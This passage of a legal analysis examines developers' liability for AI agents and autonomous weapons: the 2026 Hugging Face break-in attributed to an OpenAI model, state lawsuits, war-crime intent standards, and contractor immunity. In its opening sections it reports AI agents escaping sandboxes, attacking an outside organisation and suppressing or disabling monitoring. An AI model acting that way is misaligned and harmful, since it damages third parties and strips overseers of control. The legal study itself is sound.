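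Publicity about one incident makes it harder for developers to claim ignorance later. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to have more difficulty arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the consequences. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would say the same of OpenAI itself, since her article *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) calls it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like this one. But a general expectation is weaker evidence than a warning about a particular test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before admitting the break-in, OpenAI had described a different model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. That escape would be much better evidence of what OpenAI knew if the company learned of it before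 the July test.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The distinction matters because a developer may be reckless if it ignores a sign it has understood, but is at most negligent if it misses the sign.

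California doesn't have to show that anyone intended a break-in. A business can violate the Unfair Competition Law with statements that are likely to deceive people, even if it didn't mean to deceive them. A public nuisance claim can require actual knowledge. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court looked for proof that the manufacturers knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. That may be one reason the state stresses OpenAI's knowledge.

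Much of the evidence for that knowledge comes from OpenAI's own publications. California says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which suggests it understood the danger. The state also cites OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and calls those assurances misleading. Attorney General Rob Bonta pointed to two more recent publications, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and the other found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

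OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* could also help plaintiffs prove causation. It says that guardrails OpenAI uses for its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. Engineers elsewhere can learn from this, but a plaintiff's lawyer could cite it as evidence that OpenAI had a suitable precaution and didn't use it.

The best-known figure in the case also came from OpenAI. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control could be much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, so the figure doesn't show that there were 80 such attacks. The number still became a headline, and California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to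 provide details of all the incidents and answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Saying that every major lab has identified the problem is a weak defence to a claim about knowledge, because it implies that OpenAI knew about the problem too. The argument would be more useful if OpenAI could show that its precautions were as good as anyone's. No court has yet tested either side's account.

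The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits (Vinyas, 2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*). It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities the state names, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people deceived. A misleading safety promise to a million customers could then cost each defendant $2.5 billion. On those figures, OpenAI would have far more reason to worry about what it told customers than about how it ran the test.

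A private suit from the same month goes further in using developers' warnings against them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It quotes their executives on the risk of catastrophe, including a 2015 remark by Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Such remarks are poor evidence about any particular test. But if they helped plaintiffs win, executives would have a reason to stop discussing the risks in public. A company that stayed silent could still face claims that it had hidden those risks.

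In June, before the July break-ins, Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to put into production. The threat of personal liability could make a chief executive demand better tests, or prefer to hear less about them. The Florida Attorney General said the state was also conducting a criminal investigation connected with the shooting at Florida State University.

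### Old transcripts and new memos

Anthropic's search is the best evidence so far of an AI developer voluntarily looking for problems. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500 (Willison, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the search missed a fourth incident, so Anthropic later widened it to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

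Cohen and colleagues say that two of the first three organisations hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic might have been able to keep those break-ins secret. Toner writes that none of the policies then in force for managing risks from advanced models would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than Anthropic's, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reportedly suspected that a leading AI lab was involved.

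Anthropic's behaviour counts against the theory that liability makes developers avoid bad news, but there are other explanations. After OpenAI's announcement, refusing to check similar tests might have looked like wilful blindness. Anthropic was also registering to sell shares to the public by November, which gave it reasons to avoid unpleasant surprises for investors. One search by one company isn't enough evidence to tell which of these motives mattered.

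Searching the transcripts created legal exposure. The transcripts are evidence of what happened, and if a similar test goes wrong again, a plaintiff can show that Anthropic had been warned. The search couldn't make the earlier break-ins intentional, however, because intent has to exist at the time of the act. OpenAI's disclosure led to a subpoena from Alabama within about a month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Developers that never searched their transcripts have avoided at least some of this attention.

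Even so, lawyers are advising developers to keep more records. Cohen and colleagues recommend documenting every decision about safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved it. They say such a record can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness.

A developer's memo about the risk of a test nearly always helps a plaintiff show that the developer knew of the risk. It helps the developer only if it also shows that the test was worth running and the containment was sensible. For example, the memo is good evidence for the defence if an engineer writes that the only connection to the outside was inspected last week and that someone will watch the logs all night. If the engineer writes that nobody has inspected the connection, and a manager approves the test because a release date is close, the memo strengthens the plaintiff's case.

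Many lawyers gave nearly the opposite advice to the cyberattack investigators whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed. Timing partly explains the difference. Before an accident, a company can still act on the memo, but after one, a written report may mainly help the company's opponents.

### Punitive damages and insurance

Punitive damages can increase what a company owes if it knew its product was dangerous. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable, and the court found evidence that managers knew this and put off inexpensive repairs.

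California now requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company generally has to pay them only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved, for example by authorising or approving the conduct. This protects companies from punishment for something a junior employee hid from them. It also means a bad test result creates more legal risk for the company once it reaches an executive, who is usually the person able to stop the release.

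A developer found to have known of or intended the harm may also lose its insurance cover for it. Standard American business liability policies exclude injury or damage that was "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Courts disagree about how likely harm has to be before a company "expected" it, and about whether to look at what the company believed or what it should have realised. California law also bars insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful acts, but not its negligence, and California courts don't allow insurance for punitive damages.

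Suppose a small developer's agent does $40 million of damage, and the developer has $30 million of insurance and $15 million of its own. If a court finds the developer careless, the insurer pays $30 million and the developer pays $10 million. If the court finds that the developer expected the damage, the insurer pays nothing, so the developer loses all $15 million and the victims don't recover the other $25 million. The insurer would therefore benefit most from a test report that predicted the damage, because the report could be evidence that the developer expected it.

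Victims' lawyers may therefore have a reason to describe a knowing act as careless, and not to search thoroughly for documents that prove the developer knew. This matters less when the developer can afford to pay by itself, or when its insurance policy excludes AI altogether. Standard wording introduced in 2026 lets insurers exclude generative AI. For the largest risks, there may not be enough insurance. The private suit against the five companies cites a filing in which Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

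## Why is a weapon's malfunction usually not a war crime?

Some weapons can already select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. If one kills dozens of civilians because it misclassified what its sensors detected, the deaths may still not be a war crime. A war crime is a serious breach of the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war, and it requires a guilty state of mind. A malfunction usually suggests that nobody involved had that state of mind.

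### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Soldiers may not aim attacks at civilians. They may attack a military target only if the civilian harm they expect is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A lawful strike can therefore kill civilians, including some whose deaths the commander predicted.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians a war crime. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) points out that the mistake doesn't have to be reasonable. A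 pilot who attacks a civilian bus because they honestly but unreasonably believe it is a tank hasn't committed this crime.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, is worded differently. Under it, an attack on civilians that causes death or serious injury is a "grave breach" if committed "wilfully", and states must prosecute grave breaches. The International Committee of the Red Cross, an influential interpreter of these treaties, reads "wilfully" to include recklessness. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted that reading in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, but held that negligence alone was not enough.

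Lawyers disagree about which standard applies outside the ICC. Some follow the Rome Statute, because its drafters considered recklessness and left it out. Hathaway and Khan reply that the ICC is a court of last resort for the gravest crimes, so it makes sense for its rules to be narrower than everyone else's. Article 10 of the Statute supports them, because it preserves other international law. But the cases they cite are less consistent than their conclusion suggests. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected recklessness for one form of murder, and several of the other cases were about shelling towns or killing prisoners, which makes them weak precedents for judging someone who trusted a faulty sensor.

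The law professor Jens Ohlin worries that a recklessness standard would make ordinary warfare criminal. A commander who bombs an arms depot knowing that a few people next door will die has gone beyond recklessness, but is innocent if the harm isn't excessive. Ohlin would prefer a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan think attacking civilians and harming them incidentally are already separate issues. One way to distinguish them is by what the commander was reckless about. The commander at the depot knows the target is military, while one who fires at a vehicle without caring whether it is a bus or an army truck is reckless about whether the target is civilian.

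### A bus mistaken for an army truck

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a road and destroy military trucks. An operator launches it, monitors it on a screen and can cancel an attack. The drone misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier and fires, killing 30 civilians.

The commander's liability depends on what he knew. The duty of precaution in Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A breach of this duty can make the state responsible, but it isn't necessarily a war crime.

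| What the commander knew | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime if recklessness is enough? | Breach of the duty of precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle was a bus full of civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The drone often mistakes buses for trucks | Probably not | Quite possibly | Probably |
| Nothing, because he never asked how it performs on buses | No | Probably not | Probably |
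| The drone had passed thorough tests on buses | No | No | Probably not |

The case in the second row is harder to judge if the commander uses the drone many times. Suppose it wrongly identifies 1% of its targets, and he plans 300 attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 95%. Having read the test report, he is nearly sure that the drone will hit some civilians, though he has no reason to think that any particular target is a bus. A prosecutor could argue that he knew the deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. A court might well answer that he directed every attack at a truck.

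Article 28 of the Rome Statute also makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so a commander can be guilty because they didn't ask questions.

This rule probably doesn't cover drones. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects could be liable under it, which would encourage commanders to check how reliable their weapons are. But Mako also writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. The second view fits Article 28 better. A drone can't commit a crime, and an operator who makes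 an honest mistake hasn't committed one either, so there is no crime for the commander to have prevented. Article 28 therefore gives commanders a much weaker reason to find out what their drones can recognise than to find out what their soldiers are doing.

The operator could have cancelled the attack. If he saw children at the windows and let the drone fire, he may be guilty even under the Rome Statute, provided the court accepts that failing to cancel an attack counts as directing it. If he had only a few seconds to decide and trusted the drone's classification, he made a mistake.

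In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI to suggest targets for people to approve. According to Mako, operators reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each target, and about 10% of the targets were errors. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes an account of people acting as a "rubber stamp", mostly checking that the target was male. An operator who knows that one suggestion in ten is wrong and still approves them at that speed looks reckless. But whoever set the pace may be more to blame than the operator. Bo warns that courts may miss this, and that people have often made the same mistake after plane crashes.

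The programmer is the person furthest from the harm, and may have written the code years before the war. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* considers when a programmer could be guilty of a crime committed with an autonomous weapon. To show that the programmer caused the harm, a prosecutor would need to prove that the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and that the risk fell within the programmer's "functional obligations", roughly the duties of the job.

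Bo applies this to self-driving cars, which rely on similar object recognition. A programmer who designed the algorithm badly might be responsible for a crash. If the design was sound but someone else had mislabelled the training images, the programmer arguably couldn't have foreseen the problem. By the same reasoning, the drone's programmer would probably not be liable if a contractor had labelled pictures of buses as trucks. The case for liability would be stronger if the programmer knew that the drone confused the two at dusk and told nobody.

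Even then, the prosecutor would have to prove the mental element, which under the Rome Statute means that the programmer wanted the drone to attack civilians or was aware that it would. A programmer who deliberately added civilian buses to the list of targets would meet that standard, but hardly any programmer is likely to have done that.

Bo's test could also encourage a developer to divide the work so that checking the whole system is nobody's job. Programmers, data labellers and component makers could then each say that the risk lay outside their duties. An army could prevent this by requiring the developer to name an engineer responsible for testing, although that engineer might take the blame for everyone else's mistakes.

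### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the law of armed conflict without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She imagines an armed sea drone that patrols for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. The drone's software may be so complex, and its surroundings so varied, that nobody could have predicted the attack. Crootof would make states liable for the harm rather than prosecute more people, because she considers the weapons "too useful to be criminalized".

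Other lawyers see no real gap, because a person always decides to deploy the weapon. Bo notes that many of them would hold the commander ultimately responsible. This is a good answer to a commander who claims that the machine acted alone, but choosing to use a drone isn't the same as choosing to kill the people on a bus. The commander in the last row of the table did nothing wrong. He should have to explain his decision, and he might lose his command, but convicting him of attacking civilians would be unjust.

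Kevin Jon Heller, another law professor, accepts that there is a gap but doesn't think machines make it worse. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank hasn't committed a war crime either. Heller thinks the gap autonomous weapons create matters only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave, and he expects the weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

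Bo replies to Heller, in part, that nobody has to accept the existing gap as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison, because there are few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets and most armies plan to combine people with machines, which makes it hard to say whose error caused a strike. Heller's argument is still persuasive for a single strike, but less so for a series of strikes, because a faulty program can make the same mistake on every drone that runs it, whereas different soldiers tend to make different mistakes. A shared fault is also easier to correct, but only if someone investigates it.

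A mistaken attack can still be an ordinary crime. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence over the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 above Ukraine, which killed all 298 people on board. The men had probably mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military plane. Heller had argued that this was murder rather than a war crime. But the men belonged to a separatist force and had no right under international law to fight. A state's soldiers do have that right and are normally immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, so the case would be of limited use against an army whose drone hit a bus.

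### Strikes that officials called mistakes

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The aircraft had a human crew, but the military's reasoning about the attack would apply equally to an autonomous weapon. Its investigators blamed human errors and equipment failures, and found that none of the personnel knew they were striking a medical facility. They concluded that the failures weren't a war crime, saying the term was typically reserved for intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people administratively and charged nobody.

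The finding that nobody knew the target was a hospital rules out a deliberate attack on one, but not a reckless attack. Alex Whiting, a law professor and former war crimes prosecutor, suggested that the typical reckless commander would have had time to reflect and been indifferent to whether the target was military. The published findings don't show that anyone at Kunduz fit this description, but because the military treated intent as the test, it didn't have to say whether anyone did. Other critics asked the government to explain what legal test it had applied.

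Unlike most strikes, the one in Kunduz led to a long investigation. Azmat Khan, a journalist who wrote *“Mistakes” in War* with Hathaway, sued the Pentagon to obtain its internal assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged just over 200 of the reports credible. Hathaway and Khan reviewed those to see which errors recurred.

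In one case, a strike in September 2015 on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians. Analysts had watched up to seven men outside, some of whom opened and closed a gate for cars, and concluded that the Islamic State controlled the building. They saw no weapons but didn't find this unusual, because the group tended to hide them. Because of an equipment error, the video wasn't recorded, so no one could review it later.

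In November 2016, a task force looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria, saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. It struck a truck leaving the compound and thought it saw the cargo explode, so it got approval to strike three buildings as well. There was no ammonium nitrate, and the apparent second explosion was the first blast reflecting off a nearby building. The supposed factory was more likely a cotton gin. The military acknowledged two civilian deaths and recommended no full investigation.

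Similar reasoning led to the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Analysts thought he was preparing an attack, partly because he had loaded a package into his car gently and someone had opened and shut a gate behind the car. The Pentagon later called the strike a "tragic mistake". By 2021 the military had its own record of the error in Mosul, though perhaps nobody could have known from the gate alone who lived behind it.

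The records probably also understate how often the military chose the wrong target. Misidentification was involved in 4% of the cases the military judged credible, but was a major factor in 17% of the incidents at the sites Khan's newspaper visited. The sites weren't a random sample, so some of the difference may reflect where reporters could safely go. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) describes several deadly failures from these files, none of which led to a finding of wrongdoing. Hathaway and Khan know of no American service member who has been held criminally responsible for such a mistake.

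Lawyers look for war crimes by examining one strike at a time and asking what the people involved intended. Hathaway and Khan think this is partly why the same mistakes recur. The analyst can blame the commander, who can blame the intelligence. If nobody intended to kill civilians, there is no criminal case, and nobody has to ask why analysts keep treating gates as evidence. Hathaway, who wrote the article's recommendations without Khan, doubts that prosecuting more individuals would prevent errors caused by a faulty system. She would put more weight on states' duty to correct that system.

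The article isn't about AI, although a footnote raises the question of whether states have a duty to find and fix errors in AI systems. The same kind of error could easily occur in those systems. According to Bo, some AI targeting systems treat regular changes of phone number, combined with other signs, as evidence that a person is a fighter. If that assumption is wrong, the system could apply it to thousands of people before anyone compared the results.

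A strike in 2026 may be another example. On 28 February, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces were using an AI program called the Maven Smart System to help choose targets during the campaign.

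It is less clear that AI contributed to this strike. In March, the former officials and other sources cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed staffing cuts, overreliance on AI and old intelligence. Both accounts could be true, since people decide how far to rely on a program. The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026). Based on the findings public by then, Minab is better evidence of the danger of old data than of AI.

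In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said the crew had an outdated map, but China rejected that explanation. The law professor Marko Milanovic considers the mistake honest but probably unreasonable, because there were many feasible ways to avoid it.

### Does the intent threshold reward opaque weapons?

The table of the commander's liability suggests that an army gains little legal protection from using a weapon nobody understands, even if guilt depends on what people knew. Under the Rome Statute, a commander who has read about the drone's trouble with buses and one who never asked are both probably innocent. Avoiding the test report gains the commander very little unless the results are so bad that hitting civilians is practically certain. Reading it gains him nothing either, so the intent threshold mostly makes testing irrelevant to whether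 anyone goes to prison.

A recklessness standard would give armies more reason not to measure a weapon's risks, because a commander who read the report might be convicted, while one who never asked would probably go free. In the heating example, extra damages for known flaws stopped the developer from testing for the same reason. Extending war crimes to recklessness could still be worthwhile, because it would cover commanders who knowingly take terrible risks with other people's lives. Courts could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by applying the doctrine of wilful blindness to commanders too.

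Bo expects the mental element for these crimes to shift towards risk, so that courts would ask whether people could foresee and understand the danger of using an autonomous weapon. Ignorance would be a much weaker defence if this included dangers they should have understood, but that would be a negligence standard, which the Yugoslavia tribunal excluded for attacks on civilians. The prediction was also untested when Bo wrote in 2025, because nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

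The duty of precaution treats ignorance more severely than the law of war crimes does. Milanovic argues that an honest but unreasonable mistake about a target always breaches the duty. An army that never checked whether its drone could tell a bus from a truck would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible.

States that have joined Protocol I must also review new weapons. Article 36 requires them to determine whether using the weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. A reviewer who can't find out how often the drone hits buses has a good reason to reject it, or to allow it only where there is no civilian traffic. A developer that wants to sell the drone then has a reason to run the tests and hand over the results. (The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.)

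In principle, these duties penalise opaque weapons, but states can often avoid the penalty. They review their own weapons, don't have to publish the reviews, and haven't agreed on how many errors are too many. Bo notes that even an honestly reported error rate may be misleading, because the battlefield may be nothing like the sample of data used in testing. A state that breaches the duty of precaution may owe reparations, but Mako points out that when victims sue, the state often has immunity and the evidence is often classified. He would require autonomous weapons to keep logs that investigators could use to work out what happened.

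Logs would be especially useful after a weapon's first serious failure. In 1999 a NATO pilot bombed a railway bridge in Serbia just as a train reached it. The bomb hit the train and left the bridge standing, so he dropped a second one, which hit the train again. Ten people died. The committee that reviewed the attack for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb involved an element of recklessness. Similarly, a commander who sends a drone out again the day after it destroyed a bus can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a second such strike, unless the army recorded the first as an accident and never told him that the drone couldn't recognise a bus.

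## Who pays when an autonomous weapon fails, and does its maker have reason to test?

If a drone attacks a bus it mistook for an army truck, the victims' families may want compensation even if nobody has committed a war crime. In the United States they might try a products liability claim, arguing that a better design would have recognised the bus. Such a claim rarely succeeds, because the law protects both the armed forces that use a weapon and the company that builds it. The developer, usually a defence contractor, therefore has little reason to test the weapon unless the military demands it.

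### Immunity for the military and its suppliers

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress consented to many tort claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but it kept exceptions. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes three that would defeat most claims over an autonomous weapon. They cover policy decisions (probably including the choice of weapons), combat in wartime, and acts in a foreign country. American soldiers usually can't sue the government either, because a 1950 Supreme Court decision bars claims for injuries connected with their service.

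The exception for combat can also protect the manufacturer. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were using a partly automated air-defence system called Aegis, had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. Relatives of some of the dead sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that nobody in combat owes a duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, and that letting the families sue the manufacturers would create that duty indirectly.

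The navy's own inquiry had concluded that Aegis worked properly and the crew misread its data. The families never got to test that conclusion in court. Judges have since disagreed about how far contractors share the military's protection from lawsuits, but a contractor's claim to that protection is strongest when the military itself fires the weapon in combat.

Suing the United States in their own country's courts wouldn't help the families much, because countries generally have immunity in one another's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from lawsuits in Italian courts, even over atrocities German forces committed in the Second World War.

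### The bargain in *Boyle*

Contractors also have a defence that doesn't depend on combat. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, part of United Technologies, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict.

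In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

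The approval and conformity requirements ensure that a government officer considered the design feature in question. Choosing a military design means weighing safety against things like speed and cost, and the Court didn't want juries to second-guess that choice by holding the contractor liable.

The Court added the duty to warn because the defence would otherwise give contractors a reason to hide dangers. Reporting a danger might lose them the contract, and they would not be liable for keeping quiet. Officers would then choose designs without the information they most needed.

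An example with invented numbers shows how well this works. Suppose a developer expects a profit of $100 million from selling the drone to the army. There is a 20% chance that the drone confuses buses with trucks, and a $1 million test would reveal whether it does. If the developer reports the flaw, there is a 40% chance that the army cancels the contract. If the developer hides the flaw and *Boyle* doesn't protect it from liability, it expects to pay $50 million in damages.

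| What the developer does | Expected profit with the duty to warn | Expected profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports any flaw | 100 − 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = $91 million | $91 million |
| Tests and hides any flaw | 100 − 1 − 0.2 × 50 = $89 million | $99 million |
| Doesn't test | $100 million | $100 million |

The duty to warn makes disclosing a known danger more profitable than concealing it, as the Court intended. But not testing is the most profitable choice in both columns, because the developer only has to report dangers it knows about. The heating developer in the earlier example had the same incentive not to test when it was liable only for known flaws.

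Justice William Brennan made a similar point in dissent, objecting that the defence would protect a contractor that had missed a defect, however blatant or easily fixed. The majority had considered a stricter rule from another appeals court. Under that rule, a contractor that had helped to design the equipment was generally protected only if it had warned of the risks and pointed out safer alternatives. The majority rejected the rule partly because it might deter contractors from taking part in design, since they would be at risk unless they identified every defect.

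### What if the developer can't foresee the behaviour?

An officer could inspect the helicopter's hatch on a drawing, but a drone's tendency to confuse buses with trucks may emerge from training and not appear on any drawing. If the developer can't predict that tendency, it has no known danger to disclose under its duty to warn.

The requirement of approval might then matter more, because a victim could argue that the army never approved reasonably precise specifications for the behaviour that killed people, since nobody knew about it. This argument is strongest if the army bought a finished AI model. In *Boyle* the Court said that if the government had ordered stock helicopters by model number that happened to have the same hatch, it would have had no significant interest in the hatch's design. A developer that adapts a commercial AI model for a weapon may therefore have less protection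 than one that builds to the army's design.

But the army could approve the training data, the tests and an acceptable error rate, and the developer could argue that this was precise enough. The accident itself would not prove that the drone failed to conform. *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989) concerned a fatal F-16 crash that the pilot's widow blamed on faulty wiring. A federal appeals court treated the *Boyle* defence as covering design defects but not manufacturing defects. An error shared by every copy of a model looks more like a design defect, so the developer would probably keep its defence if the army had approved the design in enough detail.

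This gives the developer a reason to involve the army in many decisions and record its approval. That could lead to better tests if the officers know what to ask for. If they don't, their approval protects the developer without making the drone safer. The developer could do more by telling the army which conditions it hasn't tested, since each is a danger it knows about. If a court read the duty to warn as covering untested conditions, the developer would benefit somewhat less from ignorance, although it could satisfy the duty with a long list of things it had never checked.

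Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that victims would struggle even without these immunities. They would need money, time and experts to sue over complex software. A civilian's death wouldn't prove a manufacturing defect, because the weapon might have worked as designed and stayed within the law of armed conflict. There might also be no alternative weapon to compare it with. That comparison should be easier now that armies buy many kinds of drone. The malfunction doctrine could also help in principle by letting a court infer a defect, but after a strike the drone may be in pieces and its records classified, which might leave the court little evidence.

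### When a state has to pay

Under international law, the state that used the weapon can also owe reparation to the state whose people it harmed. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually simple in war, because everything a state's armed forces do counts as the state's own conduct. Intent is generally unnecessary unless the obligation itself requires it, so a state can be responsible even if a prosecutor fails to prove a war crime.

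It is harder to say whether a malfunction breaches any obligation. An army that was aiming at trucks arguably hasn't broken the rule against making civilians the object of an attack. The duty to take feasible precautions requires an army to try to avoid harming civilians, and one that thoroughly tested its drone on buses has done so. On that reading, the families get nothing when a well-tested weapon fails, even if it kills hundreds of people.

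A case from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia shows how a tribunal can treat a claimed technical error. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs around a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele, killing more than 50 civilians. Eritrea said it had been attacking the airport. Its crews were inexperienced and unfamiliar with the computerised aiming system. In 2004 a claims commission accepted that Eritrea hadn't deliberately targeted the neighbourhood, but held it liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. The commission thought it unlikely that two aircraft had made the same aiming error by coincidence. It also criticised Eritrea for doing too little afterwards to stop it happening again.

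This is encouraging for victims of a faulty drone, because the commission didn't need to identify the fault or find anyone who intended the harm. But it could hear the case only because the two countries had agreed to arbitration when they made peace.

States more often pay without admitting they owe anything. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's suit at the International Court of Justice over the airliner, paying the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. After the Kunduz hospital attack described earlier, it offered $6,000 for each death, or about $250,000 for all 42, which is far too little to influence how anyone tests a weapon.

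### War torts

Crootof proposes to close the gap by borrowing from tort law. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. Some acts would be both war torts and war crimes, just as an assault can lead to both a lawsuit and a prosecution under domestic law. Crootof argues for strict liability, so the state that used the weapon would pay even if it had been careful. She compares the problem to the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured large numbers of strangers and courts developed modern tort law in response.

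The international system has little of this kind. The International Criminal Court can order reparations to victims, but only from someone it has convicted, so it cannot order them when an accident was nobody's crime.

The proposal could make testing financially worthwhile for an army. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone fleet will mistakenly kill 100 civilians over its lifetime, and that a $30 million testing programme would reduce this to 40. If the army pays $6,000 per death, the programme saves it $360,000. If it owes $1 million per death, the programme saves it $60 million, twice the programme's cost. The programme would pay for itself once compensation exceeded $500,000 per death, provided every family could collect. If only half could, compensation would have to exceed $1 million.

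The developer would feel this pressure only through its contract. An army that had to pay compensation for mistaken strikes could fund more tests, refuse delivery until the drone passes them, or make the developer cover some of the compensation. But it could also agree to bear the whole risk. A 1958 law lets the US government promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, and a developer with such a promise would have no more reason to test than before.

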